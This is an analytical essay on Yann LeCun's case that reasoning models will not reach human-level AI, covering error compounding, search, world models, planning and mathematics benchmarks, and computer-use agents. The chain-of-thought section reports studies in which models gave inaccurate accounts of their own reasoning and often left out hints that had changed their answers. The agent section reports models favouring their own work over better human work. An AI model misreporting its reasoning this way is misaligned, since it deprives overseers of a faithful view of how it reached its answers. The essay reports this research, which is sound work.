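# Yann LeCun's case that reasoning models do not bring language models closer to human-level AI

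## What does LeCun claim about reasoning models?

Yann LeCun has argued for several years that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, will not lead to machines that match human abilities in all areas. He is a computer scientist who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their research on deep learning. After twelve years at Meta, most recently as chief AI scientist, he left at the end of 2025 to build a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs. Since September 2024, the leading laboratories have trained language models to reason at length before answering, and the models' results in mathematics and programming have improved a great deal. LeCun accepts that these models are good at both, but he still argues that they will not lead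 to human-level AI.

### How language models generate text, and what reasoning models changed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. LeCun explained the mechanics to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024, in an interview that *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes at length. No model can predict the next word exactly, so the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. This is autoregressive generation: the model produces its output one token at a time, each in light of all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, xₙ is therefore a product,

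P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

in which each factor comes from one pass through the network.

A model can use the same loop to write out intermediate steps before its answer. If it is asked for 487 × 36 and outputs the result straight away, it has only a few passes in which to get it right. If it first writes 487 × 30 = 14,610 and 487 × 6 = 2,922, those figures become part of its input, and it only has to add them. Researchers call such intermediate steps a chain of thought. Every extra token requires another pass, so a longer chain also uses more test-time compute, which is the computation a model does while answering a question rather than during training.

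OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. The method works best on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing a number with the known result or running code against tests. Training then adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

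The gain was clear on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the preview version on the public training puzzles and later released a different version to customers, so these scores do not apply to the released model.

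Reasoning models kept the same underlying design as earlier LLMs. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese called o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning) on the day o3 was announced, according to *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind considered it a strength that the model generates its thought process autoregressively, with no separate search procedure. If a reasoning model is an LLM with further training, LeCun's objections to autoregressive LLMs also apply to it, unless that training removes the fault he objects to.

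### Useful, sufficient, or a step on the way

Reports tend to summarize LeCun's view as "dead end", a phrase that combines three separate questions: whether LLMs are useful, whether LLMs with reasoning added will be enough for human-level AI, and whether better reasoning models are at least progress towards it. LeCun uses "human-level AI" to mean machines at least as good as people in every domain where people are good.

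LeCun has always agreed that LLMs are useful. In 2024 he told Fridman that they are, and that an ecosystem of applications could grow around them. In Seoul in October 2026 he granted that the approach excels at coding and mathematics, as Nam reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

LeCun's most frequent and firmest claim is that LLMs will not be enough to reach human-level AI, even with reasoning added. His December 2025 version is the most telling because it names the methods. The notes to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview, quote him on the plan to train LLMs on more synthetic data, hire thousands of people to school them afterwards and "invent new tweaks on RL". He said, "It's just never going to work." He gives part of his reason in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James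 Manyika of Google. Programs and proofs can be checked automatically, he said, but more often a person has to judge whether an output is good. He argued that experts can supply answers to the common questions, at great expense, but that there will always be uncommon ones on which a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

Some of his other statements are narrower than they sound. On a 2025 podcast quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that the field would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". That claim is about size, so it does not cover a laboratory that also adds reinforcement learning. He has also said that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI, which leaves open whether adding pictures and film to the training data could.

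LeCun is least consistent on whether reasoning models count as progress. While still at Meta, he described an LLM, on the path to human-level intelligence, as "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces. Taken literally, that would make reasoning models an advance in the wrong direction. But he has also said that LLMs may serve as the language part of a larger system, in which case improving them would be some progress. To Manyika, he distinguished a "pure" LLM, which contains no search, from systems that generate many candidate answers and keep the one that a second network rates best. He said those systems use "a very primitive form" of the search that intelligence requires, which is a milder criticism than calling them irrelevant.

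Taken together, these remarks best fit the view that reasoning models improve a component that was already strong, while the components LeCun considers decisive, a learned model of the world and planning by search through that model, are still missing. Someone could accept that LLMs are insufficient for human-level AI and still think that each better reasoning model brings it nearer. LeCun rejects this when he calls LLMs an "off-ramp", but he has argued for that claim much less than for the claim that LLMs are insufficient.

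### The record from 2024 to 2026

Six months before OpenAI released o1, LeCun told Lex Fridman that intelligent behaviour has four characteristics: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs had none of these, or had them only in a very primitive way. That May, he acknowledged that LLM output looks like reasoning to most people, but he attributed most of it to knowledge from the training data, according to Asia Business Daily's *Meta AI Chief*.

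A month after the release of o1, LeCun was still saying that language models' huge memory lets them seem to reason while they regurgitate what they have learned, according to Clark's *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (2024), a summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024), published the same week, describes o1 and its on-screen "thinking" and reports LeCun's view that today's models do not truly reason or plan. On October 18 he gave a lecture at Columbia University titled "How Could Machines Reach Human-level Intelligence". Its subtitle, which Currin quotes in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (2024), names reasoning among the abilities that AI should work towards.

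By early 2025, o3 and R1 were also public. LeCun gave a lecture called "Mathematical Obstacles on the Way to Human-Level AI", which a forum post, *Yann LeCun lecture*, summarizes as advice to build "prediction machines" instead of LLMs. In a Paris talk from the same months, partly transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he said AI needs world models learned from the senses, memory, planning and reasoning, almost the same list he had given Fridman. He told the Big Technology Podcast that year that there was "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI by scaling up LLMs alone.

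His tone hardened after he left Meta. At Davos in January 2026, he said that LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence and that the field needed a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026). In April he told an audience at Brown University that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, he repeated that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

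LeCun's position changed most clearly in his Seoul remarks of October 12, 2026. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports him as saying that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old manages without training. A Korean account of the same event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), reports him as saying that current AI only replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In 2024 he had described the models' apparent reasoning as mostly stored knowledge and made no such exception. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers works best in the two fields he now exempts.

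LeCun exempts coding and mathematics, in Nam's paraphrase, because they involve predictable sequences. That explanation fits routine work better than the hardest results. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The model had no earlier proof to replay. Mathematics is different here because a program can check a proof, whether or not the proof is predictable. LeCun had a basis for this exception earlier, when he reminded Fridman of Moravec's paradox, the old observation that chess and integrals are easy for computers while ordinary physical tasks are very hard.

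One of his supporting figures has also changed. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as an LLM reads in training. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) reported on November 30 on a more recent interview in which he estimated that the two amounts were about equal, because he now assumed a tenth of the earlier data rate for the optic nerve and a larger body of text. He drew the same conclusion from both estimates.

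### Why he rejects the word "AGI"

LeCun objects to the word "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is what most of the industry calls its goal. He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised for what helped the species survive, which is why a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. He thinks no machine could be completely general either, and cites the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

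LeCun uses "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, to mean the kind of intelligence that animals and people have. A system could have it while being well below human level. He uses "human-level AI" for what he thinks others mean by AGI. He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" for advanced intelligence in general, because it assumes nothing about human intelligence.

LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. The theorems do not rule this out, because humans are a specialised species and matching them does not require solving every possible problem.

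### His forecast and the rival ones

In October 2024 LeCun thought that human-level AI could arrive in a decade or so if researchers pursued world models. In December 2025 he forecast that it would take five to ten years at the most optimistic, and perhaps twenty or more. The range is wide because, as he told Manyika, the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and nobody can predict when those will come. He also expects the industry to recognise the change of paradigm by early 2027, according to the notes for a podcast episode, *Ep 86*.

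Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" AGI at Davos in January 2026. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to LeCun's human-level AI, so differing definitions explain little of their disagreement. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg predicted "Minimal AGI", which is a lower bar, as the name suggests. He put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026).

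LeCun's and Hassabis's forecasts are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Hassabis's range ends in late 2029, about a year before LeCun's most optimistic range begins. But LeCun expects success to come from a different kind of system.

He therefore has to reject the common inference that unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics brings human-level AI closer. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, one week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. Yudkowsky concluded that the methods should extend to anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI, and that danger might be near. On LeCun's view, human-level AI needs both a language part and a part that models the world and plans, so it cannot arrive until both are ready. If the second part will take longer, getting the first five years sooner would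 not make human-level AI arrive sooner, and a forecaster should wait for news about world models.

That argument holds only if progress on L does not change W. But LeCun told Manyika that AI will work like "a staff of diligent research assistants", and assistants who are good at code and mathematics could also speed up research on world models. The argument also assumes that LeCun is right about what is missing. A forecaster who thinks his view has a 50% chance of being right should still move their prediction of human-level AI earlier when reasoning models improve, though by less than someone who rejects his view.

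## Is a chain of thought a real search for an answer?

LeCun's older objection to autoregressive models is that their errors compound. In the 2024 Fridman interview he argued that every new token carries some risk of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, so a long answer is very likely to go wrong somewhere. Suppose that each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that the model never recovers from a wrong token. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

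P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 1% and n = 500, that is about 0.7%. On this arithmetic, a reasoning model hurts its chances by writing more.

LeCun told Fridman that independence was a very strong assumption. The assumption that models never recover matters even more. If a model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, only one token in 10,000 stays wrong, and the 500-token answer is right about 95% of the time. The chance of a right answer still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly, and at 50,000 tokens it is back to 0.7%. Repeated attempts also help if something outside the model can recognise a right answer. With 500 attempts at 0.7% each, a perfect checker has about a 96% chance of finding one.

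Experiments on early models gave LeCun some support. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen, Mishra and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running total over many turns, a task that needed no ingenuity. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, which is worse than the constant error rate in LeCun's formula, and models made more mistakes when their earlier turns contained mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. LeCun's argument therefore fits the models he first criticised better than it fits reasoning models.

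### What LeCun means by search

LeCun's current argument against reasoning models depends on a claim about search, not on error rates. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that an intelligent machine answers a new problem by search, with one component proposing solutions and another checking them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver on this idea in the 1950s, but they had not realised how quickly the number of possible solutions grows. For example, a salesman who must visit 20 cities and return home has about 60 quadrillion possible routes.

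Programs that play chess and Go search only a small fraction of the possible lines of play. One network scores the available moves, and the program follows only the best of them. A second component estimates how good the resulting positions are, so the program can drop weak lines early. LeCun says a pure LLM has nothing like this. Some systems generate many answers and keep the best-rated one, a "very primitive" kind of search that he calls generate-and-select.

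The compounding example shows why "primitive" is a fair word. If a checker sees only finished 500-token answers, the model has to generate about 152 of them on average, or 76,000 tokens, to get a right one. It would need only about 505 tokens if the checker could reject each wrong token as it appeared. Chess programs are closer to this second method.

LeCun also wants the search to take place in "an abstract continuous representation space" rather than in tokens. A representation is a list of numbers a network uses to encode an input, keeping some details and dropping others. When a plan written in words fails, the failure gives a program little guidance on which word to change. If the plan is a list of numbers, the program can calculate which small adjustment would improve the predicted result, make it, and repeat. Abstraction also shortens the search. In an interview with Gamble in *AI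 for the Real World*, LeCun gives the example of a trip to Paris, which a person plans by refining subgoals rather than listing muscle commands.

LeCun also told Gamble that chain of thought is "a very, very inefficient way" of getting prediction systems to approach reasoning. The preview version of o3 partly supports this, since it used much more computation to gain its last twelve points on ARC-AGI. But the inefficiency could be reduced, and it does not establish that a search through tokens must fail.

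### Search inside a single chain

Many reasoning models do not use generate-and-select when they answer. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports that the company tried a tree search like AlphaGo's and a network that scores intermediate steps, and gave up on both. The finished model writes one long chain of thought, with no separate selector.

Such a chain can still contain a search. Suppose a model has to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. It may first try 8 + 8 + 7 + 4 = 27, which is too much. It may then try 4 × 7 = 28, but it would have to subtract 4, which it cannot make from two eights. Finally it writes 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The same network has generated the candidates, checked them and gone back after each failure. The failed attempts stay in its input, so later steps can take them into account.

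LeCun told Gamble that LLMs cannot search for an answer and simply produce one. That is wrong about a chain like this one. He has a stronger case about the design, which does not guarantee that the model will try the important alternatives or judge them correctly. Unlike a chess program, which has a procedure for both, a reasoning model relies on tendencies learned in training.

The contrast between tokens and representations is also less sharp than LeCun suggests, because an LLM computes entirely with representations between one token and the next. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examined these representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed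 "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it usually wrote a line leading up to that word.

The model had picked an endpoint and then written towards it, which is small-scale planning among representations. LeCun is asking for a procedure that compares many plans and improves them step by step, and the experiment did not find one.

The same paper found that a model's account of its method can be wrong. After adding 36 and 59, Claude said it had used the school method of carrying the one, but internally one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested written chains of thought more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model mentioned a hint that had changed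 its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%.

These results raise problems for both sides. A transcript full of "wait" and "let me try again" does not prove that the search it describes produced the answer. But if a reasoning model does much of the work outside the written steps, LeCun cannot assume that it searches only among tokens.

### Planning puzzles

Planning puzzles avoid this problem because a program can check the plan without relying on the chain of thought. In Blocksworld, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave 600 such problems to o1-preview within weeks of its release. It solved 97.8%, against 62.6% for the best ordinary LLM. They also tested a version that kept the same logic but replaced the names of the blocks and moves with unrelated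 words. No earlier LLM had reached 5% on this version, and o1-preview solved 52.8%. But it solved only about 24% of Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved every problem in the standard set, taking a fraction of a second for each.

A year later the gap had narrowed. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a classical planner that searches explicitly. GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 tasks and LAMA solved 204. GPT-5's total fell to 152 when the names in the tasks were disguised. LAMA does not use the names' meanings, so disguising them does not affect it.

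The drop of 53 tasks supports LeCun's view that the models rely on familiar material. The remaining 152 are harder for him to explain, because remembering ordinary blocks and lorries helps little with them. GPT-5 is also more than a year older than the best models of late 2026. LeCun's 2024 remark that LLMs plan only in a very primitive way was already out of date in 2025 for puzzles that state all their rules.

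### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because there is no solution to remember. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the run of results from May, when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that Quanta Magazine counted 377 and reported that most came from a single prompt.

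The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. The function is zero at the negative even integers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x · log x of a standard estimate. AI had already proved that these zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line Riemann named, as Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes, but people still expected the full proof to take years. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050, according to Williams.

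Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had planned to work on the problem since his student days. His timeline for the proof starts on October 6, with a determinant argument that Mowshowitz attributes to an OpenAI announcement, and ends on November 16. Alpöge recognised a weaker form of Sergei Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's published arguments. Stepanov's method proves a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. It constructs a function of limited degree that has a high-order zero at every point one wants to count. The degree limits how many zeros the function can have, and each high-order zero counts many times toward that limit, so there cannot be many such points.

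Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work towards the corresponding case for whole numbers. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. They used theta lifts, which carry a highly symmetric function from one group to another, with each lift imitating some multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude proposed chaining √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would take a thousand. Alpöge thinks this step is the most likely to astonish other mathematicians. He also admits that he has little mastery of that branch of mathematics and that he is paraphrasing Claude's summary for some parts of the argument.

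He released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the code compiles, that it proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

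People trust the proof much more than they understand it. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still leaves thirteen of the necessary statements unproved on paper.

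Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done this alone. Alpöge's account supports him on the early stages, where a person with rare knowledge chose the direction. But by the same account Claude did more than fill in details, because it came up with the step Alpöge singles out. And if most of the October results came from one prompt each, new mathematics does not always require expert guidance, though this problem may have.

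The compounding argument is weak for proofs checked in Lean. If errors were independent and nobody repaired them, a proof of 17 million lines would have an even chance of being right only if the error rate were below about one in 25 million lines, and nobody writes that reliably. Such a proof is possible because Lean rejects steps that do not follow, and the author can then try others.

LeCun's account of intelligence as search holds up better. He asks for one component that proposes steps and another that checks them, and here Claude and Alpöge proposed the steps and Lean checked them. The result counts against his further claim that the search should not take place in tokens or language. Claude did compute with internal representations, but every step that Lean checked was text, and that was enough for the most famous open problem in mathematics.

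### The exemption for mathematics and code

LeCun answered this before the most famous proofs appeared. He told Gamble that LLMs work so well in coding and mathematics because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning" there. Her article was online by late June 2026, before Navier–Stokes, the October results and Riemann. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he made the same exception for these fields in Seoul on October 12, after Navier–Stokes but before Riemann. So he did not invent the exception to explain away the Riemann proof. But he did not use it to predict the models' success either, since he made no exceptions in 2024, when they were much weaker at mathematics.

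LeCun attributes the exemption for mathematics and code to their being made of symbols, but a simpler explanation may be that software can determine exactly what follows from each step. Lean shows what remains to be proved after every move, and a computer can run a program and return the result. Contracts are also made of symbols, but no program can predict how the other party will respond to a clause, and Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that solving Riemann does not help anyone negotiate a contract. If the checker matters more than the symbols, the exemption should grow to cover any field where people can build a good simulator or an automatic test, including some physical ones, whereas it should stay roughly where it is if LeCun is right.

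The Telugu news site Andhrajyothy (2026) reports that when Elon Musk greeted the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that this superintelligence still could not provide fully autonomous cars, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, quotes him as calling it "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence). He does not discuss the proof itself in either report.

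LeCun's reply to Musk is reasonable, since a machine that cannot drive is not at human level in every domain. But the reply does not settle whether a chain of thought can carry out a real search. LeCun has already mostly conceded that it can in mathematics and code, so his case now depends on tasks in which the machine must work out for itself what its next step will do.

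## Can a language model predict what its actions will do?

LeCun thinks an intelligent agent must predict the results of its actions before it takes them. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of driving beside a cliff. The driver knows, without trying it, that turning the wheel to the right would send the car over the edge. A system that learned purely by trial and error would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn that this was a bad idea, and thousands more to learn how to avoid it.

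In symbols, the driver has a function f that predicts the next state of the world from the present state s and a possible action a:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

LeCun calls a function like this a world model when a machine has learned it. Its predictions can be rough. The driver needs to know that the car will fall, but not how it will bounce.

LeCun told Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He added that he does not understand how anyone can think of building agents that lack that ability. At Brown University in April 2026, he called LLMs "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026).

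The remark at Brown is narrower than the one to Gamble. An agent that edits files or books flights is also acting, and knowing how objects fall would not help it predict what its actions will do. LeCun said in 2024 that intelligence needs some grounding in reality, but that a simulated reality could provide it. A computer that runs an agent's commands and returns the results is close to a simulated reality, and developers already use those results to train reasoning models.

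### The text-versus-vision calculation

LeCun's best-known argument that text is not enough compares two amounts of data. Developers train a leading LLM on about 30 trillion tokens. At roughly three bytes each, that comes to

30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes that each eye has about a million nerve fibres and that each fibre carries about one byte a second, so the two eyes together send the brain 2 megabytes a second:

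16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

A person would need about half a million years to read the text used to train an LLM. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun argued that a child takes in as many bytes through vision in four years and learns about gravity and object permanence within months, whereas LLMs struggle with basic physical tasks. His earlier figures put vision far ahead of text, so quantity was part of his argument. His current figures put the two level, so the argument now depends on what the data contain.

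The number of bytes in a recording measures how much storage it takes up, not how much knowledge it contains. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so a compression program could shrink video of what a child sees far more than the same number of bytes of text. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* suggests that the real information content of vision is orders of magnitude lower than LeCun's figure.

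LeCun replies that redundancy is what a system can learn. A stream of random numbers has none, because no part of it helps to predict any other, so a system can't learn anything from it. Video is redundant partly because objects persist, fall and block one another. A network that learned to use those regularities would have learned some physics.

LeCun is right that learning needs redundancy, but the amount of redundancy is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of video of a blank wall is almost entirely redundant, and a viewer learns nothing from it after the first second. Text, by contrast, can be so condensed that the sentence "unsupported objects fall" sums up millions of observations. So if two sources contain the same amount of data, we still can't tell which contains more physics.

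People who are born blind also learn that cups fall and tables hold things up. LeCun can answer that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision, as he told Fridman in 2024. His argument is then about the senses in general, which is probably what he means. The calculation also leaves out whatever evolution built into the child's brain before birth.

The comparison shows that a child can learn a great deal about the physical world with almost no text, so text is not necessary for that learning. But LeCun needs to show that text is not sufficient, which means pointing to something that models trained on text fail to learn.

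### The object on the table

In 2022, LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He said he believed no text in the world explains this, and that even a "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this". GPT-4 came out the following year. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the prediction in a footnote to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness, and wrote that GPT-4 obviously reasoned about such physical interactions with ease.

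In December 2025 LeCun replied that the models answer correctly because developers trained them to give that answer. This may be true of the table example, which had become well known. But the training examples are also text, so if they are enough to teach a model this fact, then text can convey it, contrary to what he said in 2022. In his reply he defends a different claim, that a model can give the right answer without understanding what happens.

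Varying the situation would help show whether a model understands the answer or has only been trained to give it. Friction can carry the object along only while the table's acceleration stays below μg, where μ is the coefficient of static friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.3, the limit is about 2.9 metres per second squared, and if the table accelerates faster, the object slips and lags behind. A marble will roll, unlike a book, and an object hanging on a thread just above the table will not move at all. A model that had learned only "it moves with the table" would get these cases wrong.

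An experimenter could invent thousands of such cases after a model's training ended and compute the answers with a physics simulator. Replacing familiar words with made-up ones, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with Blocksworld, would make it even harder for the model to rely on remembered examples.

LeCun might not accept the result. If he attributes every right answer to training and every wrong one to a lack of understanding, no test of this kind can count against him. His claim is testable only if he says beforehand which cases a model will fail. He came close to doing so in his debate with Adam Brown. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, he predicted there that an LLM would never be able to clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher.

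### Adam Brown's side of the debate

Brown, a physicist who works on Gemini at Google DeepMind, debated LeCun in public in late 2025. When the moderator, Janna Levin, asked whether LLMs understand meaning, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of".

As The Decoder reports, Brown compared the training of language models with evolution, which has produced eyes and brains simply by favouring whatever leaves more offspring. Predicting the next token is also a simple goal, but Brown argued that a network can become very good at it only by learning about the things the text describes. He pointed out that Google's system had outscored all but about a dozen people at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems that were not in its training data. Researchers have also found that language models contain circuits for doing mathematics, even though nobody programmed those circuits.

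Brown also responded to the comparison with children. According to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, he said that a cat learns to walk in a week and a person takes a year, but that this does not make the cat more intelligent. Chess programs need far more games than a grandmaster but become much stronger. For Brown, the ability a system reaches matters more than how much data it needed.

LeCun said that progress in LLMs was saturating, while Brown saw no sign of it. LLMs have kept improving in the year since then, most obviously in mathematics, which supports Brown. Brown's point about efficiency is also sound where mistakes do little harm, since a chess program can lose a million games for the price of the electricity. Slow learning is a much bigger handicap where mistakes do serious damage, as when a robot goes over a cliff. LeCun's claim could therefore be wrong about tasks on a computer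 but right about tasks in the physical world.

### Agents on computers

Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent at the time matched or beat the human professional's work on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

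That is hard to reconcile with "completely incapable". Still, an agent can finish a project without much foresight if it can undo its mistakes. It can run a program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. LeCun's driver has to avoid this kind of trial and error, but it works here because a failed run takes only a few seconds. The agent would need to foresee a mistake it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a client's data, just as the driver needs to foresee going off the cliff.

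A score for finished projects does not show whether an agent predicted what its commands would do or quickly fixed its mistakes afterward. Researchers could measure prediction directly by having the agent write down what each command will do before running it, and then scoring the predictions.

Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

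LeCun would predict some of this. A system that does not search among alternatives will tend to keep its first attempt, and one that overrates its own work is a poor judge of which plan is best. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and an average of 82% makes it unlikely that such agents have no grasp at all of what their actions do.

### Physics tests, robots and cars

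In July 2026 LeCun said that AI still lacks fully self-driving cars, domestic robots and the intelligence of a cat. All three fit Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. LeCun explains the paradox by arguing that evolution made people good at physical tasks and bad at games like chess, so they misjudge which are harder. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that top Go players thought they were two or three handicap stones short of perfect play until computers showed that the gap was nine or ten.

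The paradox is older than language models, however, and has also appeared in other kinds of AI, so it is not enough by itself to show that LLMs are the wrong design.

Tests of intuitive physics support LeCun's case more directly. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested models on computer-generated videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object that ceases to exist while hidden. Psychologists test infants similarly, by checking whether impossible events surprise them. People were almost always right, while most of the models did no better than guessing. Those models are at least a year and a half old, and their successors may do better. A model may also fail because it processes the video poorly, rather than because it hasn't learned the physics.

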